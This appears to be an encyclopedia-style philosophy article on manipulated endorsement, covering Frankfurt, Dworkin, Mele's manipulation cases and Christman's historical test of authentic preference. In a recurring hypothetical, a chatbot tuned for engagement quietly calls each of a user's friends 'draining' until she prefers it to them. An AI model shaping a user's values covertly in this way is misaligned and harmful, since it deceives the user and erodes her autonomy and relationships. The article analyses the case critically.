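# Manipulated endorsement and historical conditions on authentic preference

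## What it means to endorse one's own preferences

Manipulated endorsement is approval of one's own preference that results from illegitimate influence. It is a topic in the philosophy of personal autonomy, which asks when a person governs herself rather than being governed by other forces. People often defend a preference by saying that they have thought about it and approve of it. This defence usually succeeds, and it also matters politically, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as a barrier to unchecked paternalism in private life and in law.

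Since the 1970s, philosophers have asked whether a person's approval of her own preferences still counts when another party produced that approval. Many answer with a historical condition, a requirement on how a preference or an endorsement came about, in addition to what the person's mind is like now. Others hold a structural view, or internalism, on which only the present arrangement of a person's attitudes decides whether a preference is authentic. An authentic preference is her own in the sense that gives it a claim to be respected or relied on. The dispute has recently become practical too, because developers can build AI systems that infer what people want from what they approve of, and the same systems can change what people approve of.

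### Frankfurt's addicts

Both camps start from a distinction that Harry Frankfurt drew in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", a 1971 essay that Watson reprinted in *Free Will* (1982). A first-order preference is about what to do or have, such as wanting to smoke. A second-order attitude is about one's own preferences, such as wanting not to want to smoke. Frankfurt wrote of desires, and later writers on autonomy extended the distinction to preferences, goals and values.

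A person can have a second-order attitude toward a desire without endorsing it. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving for the drug so that he can understand them, but who has no wish to take any. He does not want the craving to become his will, which is Frankfurt's word for the desire that moves a person to act. Someone who does want a particular desire to move him has what Frankfurt called a second-order volition. Frankfurt considered these volitions essential to being a person, and he called a creature without them a wanton. A wanton may reason well about how to get what it wants, but it does not care which of its desires moves it to act.

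Frankfurt illustrates this with two men who have the same physiological addiction and always give in to it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires, but he does not care which one he acts on. Frankfurt then adds a willing addict, whose craving is just as irresistible but who is delighted with it. If the craving began to fade, he would take steps to renew it.

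By siding with the wish to refrain, the unwilling addict *identifies* with it and withdraws from the craving. Both desires occur in him, but he has made one of them "more truly his own", as Frankfurt put it. He can therefore intelligibly say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own and moves him against his will. The strength of his desires could not explain that remark, since the craving is stronger. Control could not explain how he differs from the willing addict either. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, observes that both men lack control over their actions but differ in how far those actions express their selves. Frankfurt accordingly held that the willing addict may be morally responsible for taking the drug and that the unwilling one is not. The willing addict's craving moves him partly because he wants it to, even though it would move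 him whatever he thought of it.

In *Constructing the Inner Citadel* (1988), a survey of work on autonomy, Christman notes that identifying with a desire can mean either acknowledging it as one's own or approving of it. Acknowledgement is too weak a condition for autonomy, because a person can acknowledge a desire that she is merely stuck with. Approval seems too demanding, because if every autonomous desire needed it, an autonomous person would have to be perfect in her own eyes. Endorsement is identification in the approving sense, which means approval of one's own preference on reflection. Christman's point about perfection is an objection to the claim that endorsement is necessary for a preference to be authentic, while the possibility of manipulation raises doubts about the claim that endorsement is sufficient.

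Frankfurt put hardly any limits on how endorsement may arise. He allowed that a person may form her second-order volitions capriciously, with no serious thought, and he was ready to hold the willing addict fully responsible even if someone else had deliberately got him addicted. In his introduction to the volume, Watson objected that this ignores the origin of second-order attitudes. He asked whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions people to like the lives it assigns them, might have second-order volitions that function perfectly well. He thought brainwashing and indoctrination seem to need a different treatment from compulsion. A compelled person's desire conflicts with what she approves of, but successful indoctrination leaves no such conflict because it changes what she approves of as well.

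Watson also worried that a higher-order desire is only one more desire, with no special authority unless the person identifies with it in turn. Frankfurt revised his account several times in reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* record that he appealed at one stage to a person's decisive commitments and later to her "satisfaction" with her motives, an absence of restlessness or resistance. These revisions help explain where a series of ever-higher desires may stop. They do much less to answer Watson's question about *Brave New World*, because its citizens are satisfied.

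### Dworkin's requirement of independence

Gerald Dworkin, who built a theory of autonomy on the same two levels, wrote in 1976 that someone who identifies with his motives may still lack autonomy if others have influenced him so decisively that "we are not prepared to think of it as his own choice". Dworkin (1981) made this part of his theory in *The Concept of Autonomy*, where his "full formula" has two conditions. The person must identify with her desires, goals and values (authenticity), and nothing must have influenced that identification in ways that make it "in some way alien to the individual" (procedural independence). The second condition requires her reflection to be free of such things as manipulation and deception.

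By 1988 Dworkin had moved the emphasis from what a person endorses to what she is able to do. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) quotes his definition, on which autonomy is "a second-order capacity of persons to reflect critically upon their first-order preferences", along with the capacity to accept those preferences or try to change them in the light of higher-order preferences and values. On this definition, a woman who has never asked herself whether she approves of her ambition can be autonomous, provided she could ask and could act on the answer.

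Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, sets out and disputes Dworkin's reasons for the change. Dworkin thought brainwashing is objectionable more because it attacks the ability to make or reject identifications than because it tampers with any one of them. He also thought that people shift back and forth in what they identify with, whereas autonomy is a feature of a whole stretch of life. Vice replies that a capacity nobody exercises gives no control over anything. She also points out that the later definition omits procedural independence, though the idea survived in Dworkin's 1988 book, where the reflection still had to be uncompelled.

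Procedural independence cannot forbid all outside influence. Joel Feinberg, whom Vice cites on this point, observed that any self that helps make a newer self is already the product of outside influences and of an earlier, less formed self. Nobody chose her first language or the people who taught her what to admire. Vice therefore reads the condition as ruling out force, manipulation, deception and brainwashing, but not ordinary upbringing. This reading also fits the distinction the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws between autonomy as an ideal, which few people may reach, and basic autonomy, which most adults must have if it is to support their legal and political standing. If ordinary upbringing ruled out autonomy, most adults would lack even basic autonomy.

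But a list of forbidden influences is not enough to settle unclear cases. In a passage that Christman quotes, Dworkin said that spelling out procedural independence means separating the influences that subvert people's reflective and critical faculties from those that "promote and improve them". We still need a way to separate them. A good teacher and an indoctrinator may each spend years talking to a pupil and change what the pupil approves of. Saying that the indoctrinator subverted the pupil's faculties and the teacher improved them only states a verdict, which wouldn't help someone who was unsure about a case. Listing "manipulation" has the same problem, because the word already implies that the influence was of the wrong kind. The 1976 wording is more openly circular, because it makes whether the choice is the person's own depend on whether we are prepared to think of it as his own.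 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) extends the complaint to all accounts that merely stipulate that some influences pervert a person's reasoning, since they leave it mysterious why those influences do so and others do not.

Irving Thalberg argued that the gap cannot be filled from inside the hierarchy by asking whether the person endorses her endorsement, and Christman sets out the steps. If an act of identification must itself be autonomous, it needs a further act of identification at a higher level. That act must be procedurally independent too, so it needs another above it, without end. If the series stops, the attitude at the top gives authority to the others although nothing has given it any. Christman called this the ab initio problem, the claim that desires can be autonomous without foundations. He added that the problem remains however decisively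 the person identifies with the desire, since a hypnotist could also instruct her to keep identifying with it after she learns of the hypnosis.

*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) sorts hierarchical theories by how they respond to this regress. Frankfurt and Michael Bratman are structural theorists, while Dworkin, Christman and Alfred Mele are procedural ones. Dworkin's requirement was useful because it opened the procedural approach by moving attention from whether a person approves of a preference to how she came to approve of it. Later proposals had to add content, including Christman's, which tests whether the person would reject a preference after reflecting on how she acquired it.

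### Competence and authenticity

A theory of autonomy has to explain two easily confused things, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls competency conditions and authenticity conditions. Competence is the ability to reflect and to act on the result, which includes rational thought, self-control, and freedom from debilitating pathologies and systematic self-deception. A preference is authentic if it is the person's own.

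A person can be competent without having authentic preferences. A woman whose guardians raised her to revere the founder of a sect may be a first-rate reasoner, patient and alert to inconsistency, yet reason all her life from premises the founder instilled for his own benefit. Tests of competence would find nothing wrong with her. The unwilling addict has a different problem. He reflects well but lacks self-control, and the craving that defeats him is not authentic by his own standards. Autonomy can also fail in just one part of a person's life. The encyclopedia gives the example of addicted smokers, who are autonomous in general but helpless about smoking.

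Dworkin's 1988 definition mainly concerns competence, and procedural independence is the part of his theory that concerns authenticity. Some manipulation damages both. For example, an education that leaves a person unable to question her own attitudes damages a capacity, and an observer could in principle detect that damage without knowing who caused it. Cases are harder for a theory of endorsement when the person can still question her attitudes and the manipulator has changed only what she relies on to do so.

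### Why a machine might rely on approval

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people want from their choices, ratings or statements and acts on the result. The simplest ones record behaviour, such as what people click, how long they watch and what they buy. This record shows which desire a person acted on, but very little about whether the person approves of acting on it. A log of doses taken would look the same for an unwilling addict and a willing one, and a system that used the log to justify supplying the drug to both would treat both as wantons, people who don't care which of their desires they act on. Designers therefore have a reason to let considered approval overrule clicks and impulses, by asking people what they would want on reflection, or whether they are glad afterwards of how they spent the evening. A similar reason started the modern literature on autonomy. According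 to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, Frankfurt and Dworkin held that decisions deserve protection when they are rooted in a person's values and overall commitments, and not when they run counter to them; we may hesitate to honour a weak-willed choice that the chooser herself would rather not make. However, a value learner that talks to people or selects what they see can affect their considered approval as well as their clicks.

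### Three histories for Ada

In a hypothetical case, Ada used to spend her evenings with friends but now prefers the company of a chatbot. She finds her friends draining and the chatbot restful, and when she thinks about this preference, she approves of it. She might have come to have this preference and approve of it in three ways.

(a) Ada weighed reasons in open discussion. Over several months she told her friends that the evenings were wearing her out, listened to the ones who thought she was making a mistake, tried seeing the group less often, and made up her mind.

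(b) The chatbot did it. Its developer had tuned it to keep users talking. Whenever Ada mentioned a friend, the chatbot described that friend as draining, in slightly different words each time. She did not notice the pattern.

(c) Ada's circumstances changed without anyone planning it. She took a job with early starts, two friends moved to the far side of the city, and an evening out meant a long journey home. She went out less and less, talked to the chatbot instead, and after a while came to prefer it.

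In all three histories, Ada ends up with the same preference, approves of it in the same way, can give the same reasons for it and is equally able to reflect. The details of how the change came about have faded in every case, so she cannot tell from memory which history is hers.

Neither Frankfurt's hierarchy nor Dworkin's capacity for critical reflection distinguishes the three histories, because in each Ada has the will she wants and the capacity to reflect on it critically. Procedural independence is the first idea that could, and presumably Dworkin would want (a) to satisfy it and (b) to fail it. But Ada's friends influenced her in (a), some of them very persistently, and the chatbot in (b) need not have lied. The condition can't rule out (b) until someone explains what was wrong with the chatbot's remarks. History (c) poses a different problem. It involves no manipulator or deceiver,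 so it satisfies a condition aimed at manipulation and deception, even though Ada had about as little say in how her approval formed as she did in (b).

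## The argument from manipulated agents

Ada has the same attitudes after each of her three histories, so if her approval counts for more after one history than after another, its weight must depend on something besides her present attitudes. Philosophers who think it does have mostly argued for this with pairs of imaginary people who think alike when they act but came to think that way in different ways. Alfred Mele has written such cases since the 1990s, and his best-known pair comes from *Manipulated Agents*, his 2019 book on moral responsibility.

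### Chuck and Sweet Sally

*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) quotes both stories. In one, Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was much younger, he enjoyed torturing animals but was not wholeheartedly behind it. He freely set out to become wholehearted about torturing animals and bullying vulnerable people, and he was morally responsible for doing so. His strategy worked, and today he stalked and killed a homeless man called Don.

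In the story, Sally goes to bed as one of the kindest people on Earth. Cyr's *Review of Alfred Mele's Manipulated Agents* includes the part in which the teenage Sally comes to see herself, with some justification, as self-centred, petty and somewhat cruel. She works hard to improve and succeeds so well that intentionally doing anyone serious harm is no longer an option for her. While she sleeps, a team of psychologists who have discovered the values that drive Chuck erase her competing values and implant his, leaving her memory intact.

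She wakes with a desire to stalk and kill her neighbour George. She has always found George unpleasant, but the desire surprises her, so she thinks about it. She judges, correctly, that it fits her values. She sees no good reason to refrain, provided she can get away with it, and that afternoon she kills him. When she falls asleep again, the psychologists undo everything they did.

Mele judges that Chuck is morally responsible for killing Don but that Sally is not morally responsible for killing George. As Cyr explains, Mele wrote the story so that Sally meets all of Frankfurt's conditions for endorsement: she has no reservations about her desire, is wholeheartedly behind it, and has it well integrated with the rest of her mind. In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) says he finds cases most powerful when someone successfully shaped her own character and manipulators then reversed it. After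 years of self-improvement, the old Sally's values are her own achievement if anyone's are, which makes it harder to dismiss the overnight manipulation as one more influence among many.

Mele also wrote the reverse of Sally's case, which Wenzel describes in *Manipulated Agents*. Manipulators give Chuck good values for a day, and he does something good. Mele thinks Chuck deserves no praise for it. So the judgement that excuses Sally does not depend on liking her, or at least not on that alone.

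An older pair of cases involves no killing. Ann is a very productive philosopher and Beth a less productive one. Their dean wants more philosophers like Ann, so he hires brainwashers who secretly give Beth Ann's hierarchy of values. When Beth reflects, she finds that her values fully support a life of philosophical work, and she embraces that life wholeheartedly. In *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, Talbert (2009) quotes Mele's 1995 verdict that Ann developed her values autonomously and that Beth has only "ersatz self-government".

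### The premises

Both pairs support the same argument.

1. When they act, the two agents match in every present attitude and ability that bears on self-government or responsibility.
2. One of them governs herself, or is responsible for what she does, and the other does not or is not.
3. If only present attitudes and abilities mattered, two agents who matched in all of them would be equally self-governing and equally responsible.

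Therefore something besides present attitudes and abilities matters.

Premise 3 only spells out the structural view, so critics have to attack either the claim that Sally and Chuck match or the verdicts about them. The argument requires the two to match only in whatever a structural theory counts as relevant, such as wholeheartedness, integration, and the ability to weigh reasons and act on them. They can differ in other ways. Sally is surprised by her desire and remembers having been kind, while Chuck remembers years of practice.

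The conclusion is modest in two ways. First, it denies a universal claim, so one good pair is enough to establish it, and history may still be irrelevant in many other cases. Cyr mentions one such case, Mele's character Mabel, who can instantly undo any change manipulators make to her mind. She is plausibly responsible for what she does, whatever her past, because she has let stand any attitude she still has. Second, Mele claims only that a responsible agent must lack a certain kind of history. He leaves open whether someone who came into existence a moment ago, fully formed, could be responsible for her first act.

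Second, the "something besides present attitudes" might not be history. *Beyond History* (Weimer 2009) lists two alternatives. Autonomy might depend on whether there are good reasons for a value outside the person's own mind, or on how she would respond in a situation that has not arisen. Weimer thinks history is the better explanation, because people want to judge the two agents differently on account of how they developed. Those who agree may still disagree about which feature of the history undermines autonomy. To decide, they compare Sally with Natalie, whose values an electromagnetic storm reverses, and with Ernie, whom a goddess designs before birth.

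### Doubts about the match and the verdicts

One way to resist the argument is to identify a present defect in the manipulated agent. Sripada, in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, reports that many compatibilists, who think people can act freely even if earlier events determine everything they do, attribute our reaction to the damage manipulation does to a person's psychological and volitional capacities. Weimer describes David Shoemaker's suggestion that implanted attitudes are not open to critical reflection and change, and that someone whose motives are closed off in this way is not acting as an agent. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) makes a stronger claim, as its title indicates, but it targets a different argument, Derk Pereboom's case against compatibilism.

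This objection works against crude manipulation. If the dean had left Beth unable to question anything, a structural theorist could point to that inability without mentioning the brainwashers. But Weimer replies to Shoemaker that a manipulator can leave the capacity for self-criticism intact and make the new values central to the victim's identity. The victim will then use those values to judge the rest of her life far more often than she judges the values themselves. Most people treat their deepest values in much the same way, so a test strict enough to fail Beth for this would probably fail Ann too.

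Wenzel suggests another reply on Frankfurt's behalf, which is that Sally may not *really* identify with her desire, because she is not herself that day. This reply keeps Frankfurt's formula but gives up his view. If identifying with a desire depends on what Sally was like yesterday, it is not a purely present attitude, and anyone who requires it has accepted a condition on her past.

A related worry is that Beth no longer exists and someone else has taken her place. If so, nobody is left whose self-government we could call ersatz. Mele notes this worry in a later paper on these cases. Talbert argues that identity matters for some questions, such as whether the woman in Beth's office must repay Beth's debts, but much less for others, such as how to respond if she steals something tomorrow.

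Other critics accept the match but reject the verdicts. Frankfurt does so outright, and Talbert gives an argument that does not depend on higher-order attitudes. On Talbert's account, to blame someone is to respond to the ill will or disregard that her action expresses. Suppose Beth, in her new zeal for professional success, deliberately injures Ann to set back Ann's research. If Ann must not blame her, Ann has to treat the injury like an accident or a mauling by an animal, even though Beth is cool and reflective and hurt her on purpose, out of contempt. Beth's values led to the act through her own judgements about what to do, and Talbert thinks this makes those values hers in the sense that matters for blame.

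Björnsson, in *Quality of will and radical value reversals*, is less sure that the verdict is wrong but doubts that it deserves much trust. His example is Billy, a devoted father of three until manipulators make him selfish overnight. In the morning Billy sneaks out to play golf and leaves the children, aged two, four and five, at home alone. Björnsson is torn, because Billy seems blameless when he thinks about the manipulation but seems to blame, at least to some extent, when he considers that Billy could have stayed. He cites a survey from the appendix to Mele's book in which people rated a similar agent's responsibility on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree that he is responsible) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was a little over 3, which slightly favors Mele's view. Murray and Lombrozo likewise found, replicating earlier work, that manipulation lowers the responsibility people attribute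 to the person manipulated, which is a weaker effect than removing it.

Björnsson also offers an explanation of why the reaction might mislead us. We blame people when we see a bad outcome as due to their failure to care enough. Which cause we see as *the* explanation of an event depends on what strikes us as remarkable. Most people would say that a house burned down because lightning struck it, while a fire engineer might say that it burned down because it had no lightning rod. A secret overnight transformation is so remarkable that we see it as the explanation of the golf outing, and Billy's indifference to his children then seems to be only an intermediate step. If Björnsson is right, Billy seems wholly innocent to us because the story draws our attention to the transformation rather than to his indifference.

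These objections weaken the claim that manipulated agents are blameless more than the claim that their self-government is defective. Ann can resent Beth for the injury and still think that the dean seriously damaged Beth's control over her own life. Talbert questions whether Beth's self-government is ersatz, but mainly to show that she can be blameworthy.

### Asking for more endorsement

A structural theorist who shares Mele's verdicts might hope that Sally fails a more demanding test of endorsement. The test could require a third-order desire, so that Sally must also want to be someone who approves of her wish to kill. But Chuck presumably has this desire, since he worked to become wholehearted, and psychologists who copy his values into Sally can copy it too. Requiring even higher-order desires leads to a practical version of Thalberg's regress, because the manipulators can implant desires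 of whatever order the test requires.

Frankfurt's appeal to decisive commitment does not help either. He wrote in 1971 that such a commitment "resounds" through the potentially endless array of higher orders, so there is no need to consider them one by one. But the psychologists can implant decisiveness as easily as Christman's hypnotist could. If anything, Sally is more decisive than people who form their commitments ordinarily, because the psychologists erased whatever might have made her hesitate.

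*Autonomy and Personal History* (Christman, 1991) considers a reading of "decisive" that a manipulator could not fake so easily. On this reading, a commitment is decisive when there are objectively good reasons for it, so that the person needs no further investigation, whatever she knows or wants. This would exclude Sally, since she has no good reason to kill George. Christman rejects the reading because it separates autonomy from people's actual decisions and judgements, and so loses the idea of governing oneself. It also would not exclude Beth, since there are good reasons to devote a life to philosophy.

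The remaining repair gives no level priority over the others. On integration views, which Christman associates with Marilyn Friedman, a person is autonomous when her motives, intermediate standards and highest principles have come to fit together. Christman replies that conditioning can produce a coherent and integrated set of desires. Sally's new values were copied as a set from a man whose values already fitted together.

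Integration looks more promising when it is measured over a whole life, because Sally's murderous afternoon fits neither the years before it nor the day after. But a structural theorist who adopts this version gives up the claim that only present attitudes count, and the version still gives the wrong answers. Christman points out that a person's brainwashers might have conditioned her so severely that she will go on developing along the lines they laid down unless someone interferes. A whole life, like a single set of desires, can be coherent and still be the product of manipulation. The woman whose guardians raised her to revere the founder of a sect may have a more unified life than almost anyone who chose freely.

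Requiring coherence over a lifetime also counts against changes that look admirable. Sally's kindness was itself a break with the petty, cruel teenager she had been. *The Desire Machine*, a paper on how changes of desire bear on well-being, similarly argues that an adult's desires are hardly a coherent extension of those she had at five, and that nothing is wrong with her for that. A test based on fit with the past would reject much healthy change and allow thorough indoctrination.

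### From blame to the authority of a preference

Philosophers devised most of these cases to help decide whom to hold responsible. De Marco and Cyr note that philosophers often set them in deterministic universes and use them to argue about whether responsibility is compatible with determinism. Beth's case is a partial exception because Mele's explicit concern in 1995 was autonomy, though Talbert observes that Mele thought her responsibility was in doubt too. None of this yet establishes whether an implanted preference is authentic in the sense of having a claim to be respected or relied on.

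Even without manipulation, a person can be responsible for an action but not autonomous in doing it. Arpaly, in *Responsibility, Applied Ethics, and Complex Autonomy Theories*, gives the example of someone who wants to act on her desire to prepare her class but reads a novel instead. On Frankfurt's early view, her will is divided and she falls short of autonomy, but she is plainly to blame if the class goes badly. McKenna, in *The relationship between autonomous and morally responsible agency*, argues that on one reasonable account of autonomy, neither autonomy nor responsibility is necessary for the other.

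To reach a conclusion about the authority of preferences, we need a further premise: if a person's history prevents her from being responsible or self-governing when she acts on a preference, it also prevents the preference from counting towards her welfare, or from giving other people a reason to go along with it. Many writers assume something like this. Christman begins by remarking that almost any appraisal of a person's welfare assumes that her preferences are "in some important sense her own". But the sense that matters for welfare might differ from the sense that matters for blame.

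Chuck and Sally are no use for testing this premise, because nobody has any reason to help either of them satisfy the desire to kill. This is true even though Chuck's desire is self-made, wholehearted and as much his own as a desire can be. The two may still differ completely in how much blame they deserve.

Beth is a better test. Suppose that, some years after the brainwashing, she falls ill and her doctor recommends the safest treatment, which would permanently dull her concentration. She understands the risks but chooses a more dangerous drug so that she can go on doing philosophy. Arpaly cites a psychiatric field guide that lists four abilities a patient must have to make her own medical decisions: she must understand the relevant facts, appreciate how they bear on her own situation, reason from them to a choice, and communicate that choice. Beth has all four. The guide does not mention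 the structure of a patient's will or the origin of her values. Even if Mele is right that Beth is not self-governing with respect to her devotion to philosophy, most people would think it outrageous for the doctor to treat her by force on the ground that her dean had once tampered with her ambitions. So Beth's preference can keep its claim to non-interference even if she did not come by it autonomously.

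Her welfare is a harder matter. Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, uses "authentic" for exactly those preferences whose satisfaction makes a person's life go better, and denies that satisfying a hypnotically implanted desire to behave like a chicken does someone any good. That seems right, but behaving like a chicken does a person little good however they came to want it. Colburn also mentions a taste for Handel that a friend deliberately induced by lending a CD, and considers it perfectly benign. A fairer test would combine the two cases, with a hypnotist implanting a love of Handel in someone who then goes to concerts with great pleasure for the rest of his life. It is hard to believe that the concerts do him no good.

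*The Desire Machine* helps explain why such cases prompt conflicting judgments. In the thought experiment of its title, surgery makes people want everything that actually happens. The paper distinguishes whether someone ought to enter the machine from whether she is better off once inside. Similarly, Beth may have had every reason to refuse the brainwashing, but now that it has happened, finishing her book may still be good for her. The paper's solution is to give a satisfied desire more weight the more its object is worth wanting. On that view, people in the machine do badly because they now want injustice and stagnation, whereas Beth's philosophy could benefit her a good deal.

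Conversely, a preference can lack authority even when the agent acquired it autonomously. Weimer recounts Mele's story of Alice, an addiction specialist who carefully decides to make herself a heroin addict to study the experience from the inside. Later she judges that the experiment is too dangerous and wants to lose the craving, but cannot. She acquired the desire autonomously and is responsible for having it. Yet a friend who cares about her has no reason to bring her heroin merely because she craves it. The preference lacks authority because of what Alice thinks of it now.

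The further premise therefore fails as a general rule. Manipulation can still deprive a preference of another kind of authority, its value as evidence. We often treat people's settled preferences as evidence of what is good for them, because they have usually tried things out and kept what suited them. Ann's love of philosophy is some evidence that philosophy suits her, but Beth's is not at first, because the brainwashers would have produced both her preference and her approval of it whether or not the life suited her. This reasoning doesn't depend on whether Beth is to blame for anything. After ten years of work that she could have found disappointing but did not, her preference would be better evidence than it was on the first morning.

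Ada's friends want to know whether to respect her answer when she turns down an invitation and whether she really is better off with the chatbot, not whether to blame her for staying in. If the chatbot's remarks produced her approval, her friends should still accept her refusals. But they should give less weight to her assurance that she is happier this way than they would if she had reached it by trying both kinds of evening, because the chatbot disparaged every friend she mentioned, whether or not they were good company.

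## Christman's test: reflection on how a preference arose

Nobody could apply Dworkin's requirement of procedural independence without already knowing which influences subvert a person's reflection. Christman relied on the person's own judgment instead of a list of such influences. He asked how she would react if she looked at how her preference came about, and he treated her reaction, under decent conditions, as decisive.

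### The 1991 version

*Autonomy and Personal History* contains the first version of the test, which applies to single desires. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire when three conditions hold.

(i) She attended to how the desire was developing and did not resist it, or would not have resisted it if she had attended.

(ii) Her lack of resistance did not come about, or would not have come about, through anything that inhibits self-reflection.

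(iii) The reflection involved is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

The first clause adds a historical condition. A man who picks up a taste for opera from hearing a neighbour's records through the wall can meet it even if he never chose the taste or thought about it, as long as he would have shrugged and gone on listening had someone pointed out what was happening. The clause covers what a person would have done because hardly anyone pays attention to their own tastes as they form. The second clause is needed because a heavily sedated person does not resist anything, and her passivity doesn't show what she would accept.

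Christman deliberately made the third clause easy to satisfy. The person's beliefs must not be manifestly inconsistent, and her desires must be transitive, so if she prefers opera to films and films to football, she must not prefer football to opera. She does not need reasons that would satisfy anyone else. But she must be able to recognize her motives through her own reflection under normal conditions. If she could recognize them only through therapy, Christman accepted that she would need therapy to be autonomous.

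Beth, whose dean had brainwashers secretly replace her values, fails the first clause because she would presumably have resisted if she had known what they were doing. Her present enthusiasm for philosophy does not change this, so the dean cannot make her pass by implanting more enthusiasm, or approval of that enthusiasm. Thalberg's regress also does not arise in the usual way, because Christman requires only that she not resist, rather than a further act of approval.

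### Mele's objections and Christman's reply

Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, pointed out that the third clause concerns only past reflection. A woman might have acquired a desire rationally ten years ago but be unable to think rationally about anything today. Christman conceded the point in correspondence and said he also wanted to require minimal rationality in the present. Mele called this "a step in a promising direction".

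The amended conditions still do not deal with Alice, the specialist who deliberately addicted herself to heroin. She did not resist the development of her craving, because she planned it. She now wants to be rid of it and is thinking rationally, so she meets the conditions, yet she cannot stop. Weimer credits Mele with the general point that full autonomy depends not only on how an attitude developed, but also on whether the person is autonomous in continuing to have it and in being moved by it.

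Conflict between desires does not by itself threaten autonomy. Mele describes a sprinter who hears a shout at the starting line and feels a weak, fleeting desire not to run. Spectators have played pranks on her before, so she has a considered policy of ignoring such shouts unless she can see that something is in her way. She runs, and Mele sees no threat to her autonomy. He thinks the case might be very different if she judged it best not to run but could not control her desire to start.

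Christman's reply, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), suggests that defects of motivation have more to do with positive freedom, meaning a person's power to put her desires to good effect. The two concepts could be divided this way, though it is odd to call Alice self-governing with respect to a craving she is begging her friends to help her lose. Christman also widened the test to cover values, character traits and habits as well as desires, and he admitted two further problems. First, what a person would have done if she had attended to the process could depend on irrelevant accidents. The man with the opera-loving neighbour might have resisted if he had noticed the music while he had a headache. Second, people can love a trait and hate how they got it. Christman's example was being able to play the piano after years with a crotchety teacher whose methods one detested.

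### The five clauses of 2009

Christman's *The Politics of Persons* (2009) contains a revised test that deals with both problems. *Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012) quotes it in full. The test applies to "basic organizing values and commitments", not to every passing desire. A person is autonomous with respect to such a value when the following conditions hold.

1. She is competent to form effective intentions on the basis of the value, with the social, bodily, emotional and intellectual skills that this takes.

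2. She has a general capacity to reflect critically on the value and on her other basic motives.

3. Suppose she reflected on the value critically and at length, in a variety of conditions, and in the light of an adequate description of the process that gave rise to it.

4. She would then not be alienated from the value. That is, she would not feel and judge that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life, organised by her lasting sense of who she is.

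5. No factors that distort reflection would constrain the reflection imagined here.

The first two clauses concern competence and the other three concern authenticity. The third and fourth together form one hypothetical statement. Christman regarded the five clauses together as generally sufficient for autonomy.

The words "in a variety of conditions" exclude rejections that depend on a passing circumstance. A person who would reject her love of opera only when she had a headache is not alienated from it. The piano problem disappears because the person now judges the trait and not the process that produced it. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, an earlier paper with much the same test, Christman describes someone who thinks her upbringing was too restrictive but accepts how she turned out, because it was not so restrictive that she wants to disown the result. He contrasts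 her with a woman who discovers that she is devoted to revolutionary activity only because captors once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she had repressed. If she would disavow her devotion on learning this, her autonomy is in doubt.

She does not need to know everything about her past. Rodríguez Apólito (2020), in *Limiting Heteronomy*, explains that the history need only be "minimally adequate", meaning consistent with accepted evidence and known causes. Rodríguez Apólito also recounts a darker piano case from the book, in which a woman enjoys playing but has forgotten that her piano teacher abused her as a child. If she would feel acutely alienated from her playing once she knew, she is not autonomous with respect to it now, even though she enjoys it and has never doubted it.

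### Why "not alienated" replaced "identifies with"

Non-alienation lies between merely acknowledging a desire and approving of it, the two senses of "identifying" that Christman criticised. (David Enoch has since used "non-alienation" for a different idea.) A man who has always been shy may wish he were bolder. He doesn't endorse his shyness, but he isn't alienated from it, because he doesn't regard it as foreign to him, and if he thought about the anxious household he grew up in, he would probably say that this is how he is.

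For Christman, alienation from a trait involves both a feeling and a judgement. The person feels that the trait constricts her like an external force, and her motivation is weakened or conflicted. She also judges that she should get rid of the trait, or at least resist its effects. Earlier hierarchical theories had little place for the emotional part. A person could check her desires against her principles without emotion and would count as identifying with whichever desires passed.

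The standard for the judgement is the life story mentioned in the fourth clause. A person cannot assess all her values at once without relying on any of them, so Christman expects her to reflect on one trait at a time while relying on the others. These include the commitments that run through her life and make sense of what she has done with it. A value can fit the story without matching her past. When the young Sally made herself kind, she broke with her past, but she could describe the break as something she did herself, for reasons she still accepts.

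### Ada's three histories under the 2009 test

Ada's preference for the chatbot on a particular Tuesday is too minor for the 2009 test to apply. But she has a settled view that her friends' company is not worth an evening, and that view organises a good part of her life. She acts on it by turning down invitations, which satisfies the first clause. She is as able to reflect as anyone, which satisfies the second. So far, the result is the same for all three histories.

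For the third clause, we have to give her the history she has forgotten. In (a), where she weighed reasons in open discussion, this might be a bundle of old messages in which she argued with her friends about whether she was making a mistake. In (b), it is the chatbot's logs, with some variant of "draining" beside every friend's name, and a note in which the developer explains that it tuned the system to keep users talking. In (c), it is her new working hours and a map showing how far away her friends now live. She has to think about the material on a free morning, again after a bad day at work, and again after an unexpectedly good evening with one of the friends.

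The third clause supplies the information, and the fourth produces the verdicts. In (a), Ada finds little to surprise her and no reason to disown her view. In (b), suppose that she has always taken pride in being loyal and in making up her own mind about people. She reads the logs, feels sick, and decides that a view of her friends acquired this way has no place in her life. She is therefore not autonomous with respect to that view, and she wasn't before she saw the logs either, because the test depends on how she *would* react. Reaching these verdicts doesn't require settling whether the chatbot lied or whether its remarks count as manipulation, which is where procedural independence got stuck.

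The verdict depends on how Ada reacts to the logs, though. A different Ada might read the same logs and think the chatbot had only put into words what she had half known for years. She would pass the test, so Christman would have to accept that two people with identical logs can differ in autonomy. He probably would not mind, since he wanted autonomy to depend on the person's own perspective.

Christman's test improves most clearly on procedural independence in history (c), where procedural independence had nothing to exclude. Ada can still fail Christman's test if it would appal her to learn that a longer journey home had determined who her friends were. She passes if she would find this a little sad and think that friendships often end this way.

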